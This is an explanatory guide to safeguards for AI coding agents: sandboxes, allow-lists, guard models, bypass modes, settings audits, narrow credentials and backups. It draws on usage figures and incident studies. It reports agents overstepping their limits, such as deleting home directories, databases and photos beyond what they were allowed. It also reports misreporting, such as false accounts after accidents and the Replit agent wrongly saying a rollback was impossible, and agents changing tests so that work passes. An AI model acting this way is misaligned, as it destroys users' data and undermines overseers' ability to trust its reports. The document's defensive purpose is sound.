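Even with Caper, only about one refusal in 13 would be correct. If one command in 100 were dangerous, nearly half of its refusals would be correct. If one in 10,000 were dangerous, Caper would block about 100 safe commands in every 10,000, and on average less than one dangerous command.

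These figures are rough, because Wu and colleagues measured the rates per task, not per command. A twin counts as falsely blocked only if Caper blocks the command that runs the tool. The number of tasks with any blocked command implies that Caper blocked some command in at least five twins, although only one counts towards the 1.0%. On the other hand, everyday work includes many commands like `git status`, which are less suspicious than a command that runs an unknown script. The 84.3% probably understates the detection rate, since about eight of the other dangerous tasks caused no harm, presumably because the agent never ran the damaging tool.

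One hundred false blocks in 10,000 commands, or five a day at 500 commands a day, may be tolerable. If the agent receives the reason for a block and finds another way, each false block takes a little time and Ana may never notice. If the harness sends refusals to her instead, she gets about 108 prompts over 20 working days, eight of them about dangerous commands. She is far more likely to read those than 10,000 prompts that include ten dangerous commands.

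She can improve the ratio by having the guard model check only commands that aren't on her allow-list. If the list covers 9,000 of the harmless commands, the guard sees only 1,000, including all ten dangerous ones. It would then make about ten false blocks instead of 100, and almost half of its refusals would be correct. This works only if the commands on the list are harmless, which is another reason to keep `make clean` off it. The delay and GPU load also fall in proportion to the number of commands checked.

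### Trying a guard model on old commands

Ana can measure false blocks on her own work instead of relying on someone else's benchmark. Her session log contains hundreds of commands. She can send each one to the guard model, with the request that led to it, and record the verdicts without running the commands. If the guard blocks none of 300 harmless commands, its false-block rate on that kind of work is probably below 1%. If it blocks 40, the rate is about 13%, and she will soon be tempted to turn it off.

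Measuring what the guard catches is harder because her log contains few accidents. She can write 20 or so harmful commands based on mistakes she fears, such as the deletion with a wrong path or an update to the live database, and pair each with a harmless version. The guard should give the two versions different verdicts. If it doesn't, the difference is probably in a file the guard wasn't given, and the harness needs to also send that file or run the command in a snapshot first.

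## How often safeguards are switched off, and how to keep them on

Ana's sandbox, allow-list and guard model protect her only while they are on. People often turn safeguards off because they get in the way, and some safeguards stop working without anyone choosing to turn them off. Nobody has measured how often this happens across open-source frameworks. The best figures come from Claude Code, a proprietary product.

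### Six ways a safeguard ends

| What happens | What is lost | What can remain | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user starts the agent in bypass mode | Ordinary confirmation prompts | Deny rules in some harnesses, and the sandbox if it is on | One session, or every session if bypass is the saved default |
| The user clicks "don't ask again" | Prompts for one command or pattern | Prompts for everything else | Until someone deletes the rule |
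| The user writes a broad allow rule, such as one for every Python command | Prompts for almost anything the agent might do | Deny rules, and the sandbox if it is on | Until someone deletes the rule |
| The user agrees to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox | The sandbox, for that command | The sandbox for later commands | One command |
| The user raises or removes a limit | Some or all of the protection against loops | Any other limits | One run, or until someone changes it back |
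| One setting overrides another | Whatever the stricter setting covered | It varies | Until someone notices |

Bypass mode and broad allow rules remove nearly all of the protection that prompts give. Clicking "don't ask again" removes less if the saved rule covers only something harmless, like `git status`, but the same click can save a much broader rule. The security company UpGuard (2026) explains that when a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to save a rule broad enough to cover the next variation. A user who only wants to stop answering the same question may then accept a rule that lets Python run any script.

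Overrides are the hardest to notice. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) set Anthropic's Claude app to require approval and found that an automatic reviewer sometimes approved actions without telling the user. In one test, the app created an e-mail draft this way. The problem is simpler in OpenClaw, where a deployer can set a minimal tool profile for the whole installation, but an agent's own looser profile overrides it.

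### What Claude Code's figures count

When it made auto mode the default, Anthropic published these figures for June 2026:

| Share | Of what | What happened | Effect on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Interactive sessions | Started in bypass mode | Removes them |
| 62% | Users | Had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Removes or narrows them |
| 49.5% | Active command-line users | Had written an allow rule for shell commands | Narrows them, or removes them if the rule is broad |
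| 5% | Unclear | Had a rule that allows every shell command | Removes them |
| 43% | Unclear | Had a rule that allows an interpreter, such as Python or Node, to run any code | Almost removes them |

The 62% figure includes both users who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command and users who always work in bypass mode, so it is not the share of users who have turned prompts off.

It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who had written a rule, but broad rules are common either way. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows almost anything. If they are shares of the rule writers, about 24% of active users had such a rule. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

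The 25% is a share of sessions, not people, so heavy users count for more. They also seem to use automatic approval more. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. The share rises to over 40% as users gain experience, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a forum post that reproduces the company's summary. The 25% also includes sessions inside containers, where bypass mode may be sensible, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were.

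The June figures predate auto mode becoming the default, so the share of sessions in bypass mode may be lower now. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, but it leaves them in the settings file. They apply again when the user switches to another mode, which may reactivate a Python rule the user had forgotten about.

Many open-source frameworks collect no comparable data, and it isn't clear whether their users would be more or less likely to turn prompts off. Codex CLI's sandbox lets most commands run without a prompt, which gives users one less reason to bypass prompts. But people who host their own models usually have no guard model to answer prompts for them, so they often have to choose between answering every prompt and turning prompts off. In OpenClaw, prompts are off by default, so the useful figure would be how many people turn them on.

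### Evidence from settings files, scans and logged sessions

Several researchers have gathered data that bears indirectly on how often safeguards are switched off. UpGuard collected Claude Code settings files from GitHub. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examines configuration files for several harnesses. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites scans for OpenClaw installations on the internet. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyse logs of real coding sessions.

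| Source | What it covers | What it found | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard | 18,470 local settings files for Claude Code, public on GitHub | 22.2% allow any `rm` command, 14.5% any Python code and 2.6% any `bash` command; 1.1% have a deny rule | Probably too high for allow rules and too low for deny rules |
| Madatha | 6,145 agent configuration files, from a study of 10,008 public repositories | Under 1% declare permission limits | Understates protection |
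| *ASTELD* | OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet in late March 2026 | About 500,000, of which over 30,000 had serious security risks | Leaves out private installations |
| Baumann and colleagues | Almost 18,000 sessions from over 700 public repositories | Users interrupt the agent in 4.5% of turns | Early adopters who chose to publish their logs |
| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent did | Leaves out problems nobody mentioned in the chat |

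Only UpGuard's study comes close to measuring how often users loosen safeguards. More than a fifth of the settings files it examined contain a rule that would let Ana's agent run `rm -rf "$OUT"` without asking. That share may be too high, because these files exist mainly to record permissions, and a user who has never granted any may not have one. Developers also normally keep the files out of repositories, and those who publish them may be less careful than average. Deny rules may also be in a different settings file. But the share could be too low, because the files wouldn't show that a user had started a session in bypass mode with a command-line option.

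UpGuard's results are also about files, and one developer can publish several. The data therefore can't support the share of developers given in the title of UpGuard's press release about the same research, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026). "Unrestricted" is also too strong, because a rule allowing `rm` doesn't permit other commands.

The results still fit reasonably well with Anthropic's. Between 14.5% and 28.9% of the files allow any Python or any Node code, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Anthropic's figure should be higher because it counts people, not files, and one person may have many projects.

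Madatha's result is weaker evidence. It rests on 31 files that declared limits, and Madatha calls the program that found them fragile and the result only indicative. Many of the files searched are instructions to the model, such as CLAUDE.md, where permission settings don't normally go. A file that declares no limits also leaves the harness's defaults in place. Codex, for example, sandboxes commands whether or not a project's files mention sandboxing.

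*Scanning the Harness* (2026) checks 3,171 repositories for risky settings. The repositories came from plugin marketplaces, curated lists and similar sources, which over-represent people who publish agent tools, and the study excluded 1,633 repositories that contained only instruction files. The sample therefore doesn't closely match Ana's situation.

Some people believe they have a safeguard when they never had one. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined security rules that developers had written in 481 public CLAUDE.md files. Only about 4 to 16% of the rules matched a control built into Claude Code, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, a deny rule could enforce "Never run npm publish", but no built-in setting can recognise a customer's secret in a log. Even where a control exists, writing the rule in CLAUDE.md doesn't turn it on. Some developers may enforce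 their rules in other ways, such as automated checks on new code, which Yan didn't examine.

The OpenClaw scans show that people change defaults. The gateway is local-only by default, so most of the 500,000 installations they found probably had an altered setting. *ASTELD* attributes this to mistakes in Docker set-ups, cloud deployment and deliberate choice. We can't calculate the percentage of installations affected because nobody knows how many exist in total. The figures also measure exposure to outsiders, not whether the sandbox or prompts were on.

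The two session datasets show how people supervise agents, but neither analysis measures which safeguards were on. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Users interrupted at similar rates however much of the code the agent wrote, so people who delegate nearly everything evidently still watch some of the time. The two datasets overlap because Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from SWE-chat.

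Surveys add little evidence about how often people switch safeguards off. Seven of the 33 people in Prasakis's survey had stopped using a sandbox, but the sample is too small and informal to estimate how common this is.

### Why people switch safeguards off

Users most often complain that safeguards interrupt them. Zhong and colleagues write that users turn on YOLO mode because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, so most of that effort changes nothing. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of permission prompts and were leaning towards bypassing the checks entirely.

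Employers also have a motive to reduce prompts. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Managers who see that number will want fewer prompts, even though the difference may exist only because the most productive engineers adopted auto mode first.

Some interruptions come from the model rather than the harness. Tang and colleagues found that some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to. Bypass mode can't stop these questions because they are part of the model's reply, so a user who turns off the harness's prompts in frustration loses a safeguard and still gets the questions.

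Safeguards also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user needed the protection off for only one job, and a copy of the project would have made that safe.

Nobody is there to approve commands during an unattended run. If Ana schedules a report for two in the morning and the agent needs approval for one command, the job stops and she finds an error message at breakfast. After this has happened twice, bypass mode seems like a fix. An allow-list that permits only the commands the job needs would also let it finish, but she would have to write the list first.

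All of this feels reasonable after a long time without an accident. Suppose that one command in 5,000 is destructive and Ana approves 50 a day. She would see a destructive command about once every 100 working days, and would have a better than even chance of going three months without one. Three months without one would therefore be weak evidence that she doesn't need the prompts.

### Bypass mode in a disposable container

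Bypass mode is sometimes the right choice. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends it only for isolated, disposable containers or virtual machines, and Anthropic's documentation from 2025 restricts it to Docker containers without internet access. The reasoning is that a permission prompt protects whatever the command could damage. If a container holds only a copy of the project and can't reach anything else, the worst mistake loses only the work done since the last saved result. Reading hundreds of prompts to prevent that loss wastes attention that would be better used to review the finished work.

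Ana's present container doesn't qualify, because it has write access to her original project and holds working credentials for outside services. To make it disposable, she would have to:

- give the agent a clone of the project and copy the results out after reviewing them
- remove the database and mail credentials, or replace them with test versions
- turn off the network, apart from the connection to the model
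- keep a time limit on the run, since bypass mode does nothing about loops

A self-hosted model makes the third condition easier to meet, because Ana's agent needs to reach only her own model server. An agent that uses a hosted model needs a connection to the provider.

If she saves bypass mode as the default in her own settings, it also applies the next time she starts the agent on her ordinary machine. Passing it as an option in the command that starts the container limits it to that session. If a repository's settings file specifies bypass mode, Claude Code ignores that setting and starts the session with manual approval, according to the handbook.

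People can also remove most prompts and keep the sandbox. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a settings file that allows every shell command and file edit, but turns on Claude Code's sandbox and blocks web tools and access to folders that hold keys. Someone who only counted allow rules would think the file's owner had given up on safeguards. This set-up probably protects against accidents better than a careful allow-list with no sandbox, although the agent can still damage anything in the project.

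### Settings the agent cannot change

An agent that can edit its own configuration can remove its safeguards without meaning any harm. A model that gets a permission error may try to fix it by changing the permissions. This could happen in the social science example unless the harness protects the settings file separately, because the file is inside the project and the agent is allowed to edit any file there.

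*Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*, a case study published in May 2026 by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats it as a basic requirement that kill switches, network rules and logging run in a layer the agent can neither reach nor modify. IMDA drew on the experience of government agencies and of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. The case study gives recommendations and does not report measurements. Much of it concerns attacks, but this advice works equally well against mistakes.

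OpenClaw keeps its configuration in `~/.openclaw`, and its security guide treats anyone who can change that folder as a trusted operator. An agent that runs commands on the host under Ana's account can change the folder too, but not if its tools run in a sandbox that leaves the folder out. If the whole harness runs in a container, the configuration is also inside the container, so Ana should mount the configuration file read-only. This may stop the harness from saving new "always allow" rules, which is a small loss. On a machine without containers, a separate user account for the agent gives similar protection, as long as that account can't write to the configuration.

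IMDA also recommends enforcing human approval in the software, not just in the prompt. For example, if a user asks OpenClaw to clean up a folder, the agent should show what it will delete and wait for approval.

In a company, an administrator can pin settings so that individual users can't loosen them. Claude Code reads these settings from a managed settings file, which can set the permission mode sessions start in or turn off auto mode. Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. But pinning can fail without warning. According to the handbook, Claude Code skips a managed settings file it can't read, so an error in the file's access rights could leave everyone without the policy.

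Ana is her own administrator, so she can unpin anything she pins. Keeping the strict policy under an account that needs a separate password still helps, because the agent can't change it and Ana has a moment to reconsider when a prompt annoys her. In OpenClaw, she can also save a strict command policy on the host, which generally overrides a looser one in the configuration.

### What OpenClaw's security audit flags

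Besides the unused sandbox settings and ineffective deny patterns described earlier, `openclaw security audit` reports several ways in which one setting can undo another:

| Finding | What it means for accidents |
|---|---|
| Commands are set to run in the sandbox, but sandbox mode is off | OpenClaw refuses the commands, and the deployer may be tempted to move them to the host |
| The minimal tool profile is overridden for one agent | That agent has tools the deployer meant to remove |
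| `tools.exec.applyPatch.workspaceOnly=false` | The agent's patch tool can change files outside its workspace |
| ACPX's `permissionMode` is `approve-all` | Coding agents that OpenClaw runs through this plugin get approval for everything |
| Tools from plugins are reachable under a permissive policy | An add-on can act where the deployer expected a restriction |

OpenClaw's recommended order for handling the findings is better suited to preventing attacks than accidents. It starts with agents that strangers can contact and installations exposed to the internet. For someone mainly worried about a mistaken deletion, the findings whose names begin with `sandbox` or `tools.exec` are a better place to start.

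The `--fix` option restricts open group chats, restores the hiding of sensitive details in logs and tightens access to OpenClaw's own files, but it doesn't turn on the sandbox or confirmation prompts. The report lists full permission for host commands only as a warning, so a deployer who skims for critical findings can miss the most important setting.

With `--json`, the audit produces output that a script can read. Ana could save this output once she is happy with her settings and compare it with a new audit every week. Any new line means she, an update or the agent has changed something. The audit mostly checks settings, though `--deep` also tries to contact the running gateway. It can't check whether she has a backup or her time limit is long enough.

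### Testing after an update

IMDA advises deployers to test their controls by attempting actions that the controls should block, because underlying system settings can stop a policy from taking effect. A few harmless tests cover most of Ana's set-up:

| Test | What should happen | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Create an empty file in her home directory, outside the project | It fails, or the file appears only inside the container | The sandbox is off, or she has mounted too much |
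| Run `uname`, which prints the name of the operating system and isn't on her list | A prompt appears | Prompts are off, or a rule is broader than she thought |
| Fetch a public web page with the network off | The connection fails | The sandbox has network access |
| Delete a scratch file made for the test, with Ana rejecting the prompt | The file is still there, and the agent doesn't try another way | The harness doesn't enforce the refusal, or the agent ignores it |
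| Start a ten-step task with a limit of three steps | The run stops early | The limit isn't in force |

The model may decline to try, or may report a failure without making the tool call, so Ana should check the session log for the call and the harness's response. If there was no call, she hasn't tested the safeguard.

According to IMDA, OpenClaw released more than 100 updates between its launch in November 2025 and 27 April, or more than one every two days. Few people will run five tests that often. IMDA recommends installing updates promptly because many contain security fixes, but an update can also loosen a default, as version 2026.4.2 did. Ana could install security fixes as they appear and other updates once a week, and run the tests from a saved list each time.

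If a test fails, Ana needs to know what changed. IMDA suggests keeping logs in a permanent folder, since logs in OpenClaw's default location are lost when the computer restarts. It also recommends restoring the agent's environment to a known good state after any strange behaviour. Ana would therefore keep a copy of her configuration and container image where the agent can't write, and rebuild from them before looking for the cause.

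## Checking the safeguards against reported accidents

Ana can test whether her sandbox and prompts work, but those tests don't show whether she has guarded against the accidents she is likely to have. The best evidence of which accidents to expect is what has gone wrong for other people.

### 290 reports of file misuse

The largest study, by Zhong and colleagues, covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, involving 13 harnesses. Of these reports, 205 are GitHub issues, 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

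The reports include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated harm. The harm figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each row excludes reports where the answer is unknown.

| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or corrupted files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
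| Did the harm reach outside the project? | Yes 42% (system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing were wrong 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover the files? | Easily 31%, with a lot of work 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

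If 42% of the reports involve harm outside the project, the other 58% involve harm only inside it. A sandbox that lets the agent write to the project gives little protection against harm inside it. Users also can't count on the agent to alert them, because in more than two thirds of the reports it didn't detect that something had gone wrong.

Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes in all 290 reports. One report can have several.

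| Role | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action 130, instructions not followed 56, prompt injection 21 |
| Harness | 218 | Failed safeguards 147, policies too rigid for the task 130 |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval 80, uninformative prompts 31 |

The 147 failed safeguards include the 77 cases in which shell commands escaped the rules for built-in tools, 52 in which command rules misclassified a command's effect, and 41 in which the sandbox was too strict or too loose.

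The three totals add up to 491, so the average report involves 1.7 of the three roles. In a typical accident, the model might make a mistake that a command rule doesn't catch and that the user has approved in advance. Fixing any one of these might have prevented the accident.

The harness total is high partly because the researchers counted weaknesses, many of which are flaws in a harness. But even if all 132 exploits and weaknesses had a harness cause, at least 86 of the 158 incidents would have one too.

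Several of the harnesses have no sandbox or leave it off by default, so sandboxes had fewer chances to fail. The figures of 41 and 80 therefore don't show that sandboxes fail half as often as automatic approval.

### What the reports leave out

The reports can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without harm, and people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a lost paragraph. Five coding products account for 255 of the 290 reports, so the percentages may apply poorly to personal assistants such as OpenClaw.

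The labels also involve some judgment. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. They also built YoloFS to fix the problems they identified, which gave them some reason to emphasise those problems.

The totals combine attacks and accidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates harm that someone suffered from harm that researchers only showed to be possible. It puts the Replit database deletion in the first group and a demonstrated e-mail attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in the second. The file study's figures on harm would be more useful to Ana if they were split the same way.

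The study also covers only files. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) has a broader catalogue of 199 incidents, 72 of which caused harm in real use. The most common causes of those 72 were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21), meaning that an agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope it would normally need. In one example, coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts.

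### The same model in four harnesses

An experiment can also count the runs without an accident. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four harnesses the same 500 harmless tasks and counted the runs in which the agent did something the user hadn't authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some production passwords. An agent that deletes `.env.old` along with the junk has tidied the folder but exceeded what the user authorised.

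Three models ran in all four harnesses, which makes it possible to compare harnesses with the model held fixed.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |

OpenHands had the lowest overreach rate with every model and completed the most tasks, although its rates leave out runs that timed out. With GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, the other three harnesses had almost the same overreach rate.

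Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking before it continues. That is plausible, but they didn't test the same harness with confirmation on and off, and the four harnesses may also differ in their standing instructions and tools. They also say they ran their tests with the permission gate disabled, so it is unclear how much a confirmation prompt contributed. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of harness matters, but weaker evidence about which safeguard is responsible.

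The percentages aren't accident rates, because every task contained a trap and reading a sensitive file without permission counted as overreach. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the software had flagged turned out to be fine. All of these false alarms came from one type of task.

In a smaller test with Claude Code on 76 tasks, removing a clear statement of what the agent may touch raised the rate of overreach from between 0 and 3.9% to between 15.8 and 21.1%, depending on the model. The effect was much smaller in the full set of tasks, at 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6.

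### Five accidents

Individual cases can show which safeguard was missing, although most of the details come from the people who lost the files.

**A home directory deleted through Codex.** In July 2026 Matt Shumer, founder of an AI start-up, reported that Codex had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a clean-up. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent that was reviewing the work got the value of HOME wrong and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. Shumer stopped it partway.

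Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every deletion reported that week happened in full access mode with no sandbox. OpenAI, in a statement reproduced by Willison, more cautiously called this the most common situation.

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The post has since disappeared. The agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which are links to folders stored elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated the links as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The agent had written the clean-up script itself, according to a French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement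 103 secondes*. The user had told it to change only a test copy.

**Claude deleted 700 GB while testing a sandbox.** In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to write a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and clean up afterwards. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude suggested a check for agents that were still running, which Guillemot rejected as too complicated. Claude then decided to test the script's safety. In a post that Campbell (2026) reproduces, Guillemot says that Claude did this by running `rm -rf` on the home directory, and that the sandbox didn't work.

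In April 2026 a Cursor agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with the backups stored on the same volume. According to the founder's account (lifeof_jer, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken.

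In early 2026 the investor Nick Davidov let Claude Cowork, a general-purpose agent, organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete only temporary Office files. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* reports that the agent deleted a folder of at least 15,000 family photographs, covering fifteen years, with terminal commands that bypassed the Mac's Trash.

| Accident | Status of the account | What was in place | What was off or missing | What would have stopped or reduced the harm |
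|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex home directory | User's report; OpenAI confirmed similar cases | A user watching the run | Sandbox, according to Vaughan | A sandbox around the project would have stopped it |
| Windows junctions | User's claim | An instruction to change only the test copy | An enforced boundary around that copy; a remote backup | A container holding only the test copy would have stopped it |
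| 700 GB | User's claim | An untested sandbox that the agent had written | A working sandbox around the test | A container, or a test on scratch files, would have stopped it |
| PocketOS | Founder's account | Written safety rules; backups on the same volume | Confirmation; a restricted access token | A token without the right to delete would have stopped it |
| Photographs | User's report, retold by a vendor | Permission limited to temporary files; iCloud | An enforced boundary around those files | A sandbox without the photographs would have stopped it; iCloud let Davidov recover them |

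An enforced boundary on files would have stopped four of the five reported accidents. This supports setting up the sandbox first, but the way the cases were selected favours that conclusion. Journalists tend to cover spectacular losses, and in four of these cases the agent deleted files far from where it was supposed to work.

Three of the users had already told the agent what it was allowed to touch or which rules to follow, but no technical control enforced those limits.

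The other safeguards would have helped less. A command rule would probably have checked only the name of the junction clean-up script, and a confirmation prompt would probably have shown only that name. With a time limit of one minute per command, the script could still have deleted about 28,000 files, assuming it worked at a steady rate. In the Codex case, a rule against deleting the home directory could have worked if the path appeared in the command's text.

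OpenAI has since added a check of this kind to Codex, which now verifies a deletion's target before deleting anything, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which cites The Decoder. If the check is part of the open-source harness, people who host Codex themselves get it by updating. It may not help with deletions inside a script, as in the junction case.

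### Mistakes inside the project

The safeguards are weakest against wrong edits to files the agent is supposed to edit. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that emptied files, replaced source files with placeholders, or replaced real data with invented data. Some agents changed a program's tests to make them pass instead of fixing the program.

Each safeguard can let these edits through. The sandbox allows edits inside the project. Command rules don't apply if the agent uses a built-in editing tool, and a single edit doesn't trigger a step limit. A guard model could compare the edit with the request, but it would need to understand the code about as well as the agent does. A confirmation prompt can show the changed lines, which works for small edits if the user reads them.

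In a simple example reported by Adversa AI, a user asked Gemini CLI to reorganise a folder. The agent tried to create a new folder, misread the failure as a success, and moved the files to a destination that didn't exist. When a destination folder is missing, a move command can give the file that folder's name instead, and each file may replace the one before it. Every command looks harmless, and all the damage can happen inside a folder the agent has permission to change.

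Reviewing changes before they take effect helps more here. YoloFS and Docker's clone mode both leave the original files unchanged until the user accepts the result. If Ana uses neither, she can commit her work before each session and read the differences afterwards. She should look first at deleted files, files that have become much shorter, and changes to tests. An automatic check could block merging of any change that touches the tests until she has looked at it.

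### Valid calls to outside services

The agent deleted PocketOS's database with a correctly formed request and a valid token, and the hosting service, Railway, accepted it. A sandbox that allowed connections to Railway would have let the request through, and so might a command rule that allowed the program making it. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) contrasts Railway with GitHub, which makes people type a repository's full name before deleting it.

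Docker describes a similar accident at Amazon in December 2025. A coding agent with an engineer's full credentials chose to delete and recreate part of a live service, with no confirmation prompt. AWS's Cost Explorer was then unavailable for 13 hours in one mainland China region. Amazon blamed user error, not the AI. Docker sells sandboxes, so it has an interest in publicizing such accidents, but its main recommendation is to give the agent its own identity with narrower permissions.

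Narrow credentials make the outside service refuse the action. Like a spending cap on the account, they work outside the harness, and nobody has to recognise the mistake in advance. For Ana's agent, they might look like this:

| Service | Credential for routine work | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Read-only account | Changing or deleting orders | A report with wrong figures |
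| Order database, when the agent has to update orders | Account that can update certain columns but not delete rows or tables | Losing whole orders | Wrong values in those columns |
| Mail service | Key that can create drafts but not send them | Sending the newsletter by mistake | A bad draft |
| Shared Git repository | Right to push to the agent's own branches | Overwriting colleagues' work | A bad proposal that someone merges |
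| Hosting company | No credential at all | Deleting the server or its backups | Nothing through this account |

Some services offer only one kind of key. If the mail service is one of them, Ana can keep the key out of the container and send the newsletter herself. She also has to remove old, broader credentials from files the agent can read, because an agent that gets a permission error might find a more powerful key in a forgotten settings file.

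The broader credentials should still exist, because someone will occasionally need to delete a table. Ana can keep them in her own account and run the command herself, so that the agent can propose it but can't carry it out.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup is the only measure here that helps with every kind of lost or damaged file, including a wrong edit that passed all the other checks, though it doesn't prevent the accident. Whether it works depends mainly on whether the agent could damage the copy too.

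In November 2026 Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to the law professor William Baude, who had asked it to renumber some pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered them from Dropbox's version history. PocketOS was also lucky. *The Nine-Second Database Deletion* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that its most recent recoverable backup seemed to be three months old, but Railway restored the data from internal disaster backups that it didn't advertise as part of its service.

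| Accident | Copy | Could the agent damage it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Backups on the same volume | Yes | Deleted with the database |
| PocketOS | Railway's internal backups | No | Data restored |
| Windows junctions | Local Git history | Yes | Damaged beyond recovery |
| Photographs | The Mac's Trash | The deletion bypassed it | No help |
| Photographs | iCloud's 30-day retention | It had not | Photographs restored |
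| Lecture notes | Dropbox's version history | No | Notes restored |

The surviving copies were all held by another company, and in at least two cases recovery depended partly on luck. Davidov's photographs would have been lost if nobody had noticed within 30 days.

Git alone is not enough. As Zhong and colleagues point out, it misses files outside the repository and files the user has told it to ignore. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which the agent can delete or overwrite. A remote repository protects that history only if the agent can't overwrite it there.

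A plain synchronised folder has a different weakness. If the agent empties a file, the service soon replaces the good copy with the empty one, so Ana needs older versions as well as the latest. She can still lose any work done since the last backup, and she has to notice the damage before the last good version is deleted. With hourly backups kept for 90 days, she would lose at most about an hour's changes from an accident she noticed within that time.

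For her shop, a reasonable arrangement would be:

- a commit before each session, which a job outside the container pushes to a repository the agent has no credentials for
- hourly versioned backups of the project and her other files, including those Git ignores, under a separate account
- daily database backups in an account that the agent and the database's own credentials can't reach
- a trial restore of one folder and one database table every month or so

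The trial restore is the easiest step to skip, but it gives Ana a way to check what an agent tells her after an accident. In the Replit case, the agent told the database's owner that it had destroyed every earlier version and a rollback was impossible. Adversa AI reports that the owner tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

File backups may not be enough if the agent damages the operating system. In a GitHub issue, a user claims that Codex CLI, told only to reboot a server, destroyed its containers and systemd, the program that starts and manages the server's services (lasertiger, in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*). The user puts the cost at more than $10,000. Restoring a snapshot of the whole machine would normally be quicker than rebuilding it by hand.

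A backup can't undo a leaked password or a sent newsletter, so Ana depends on keeping the credential away from the agent.
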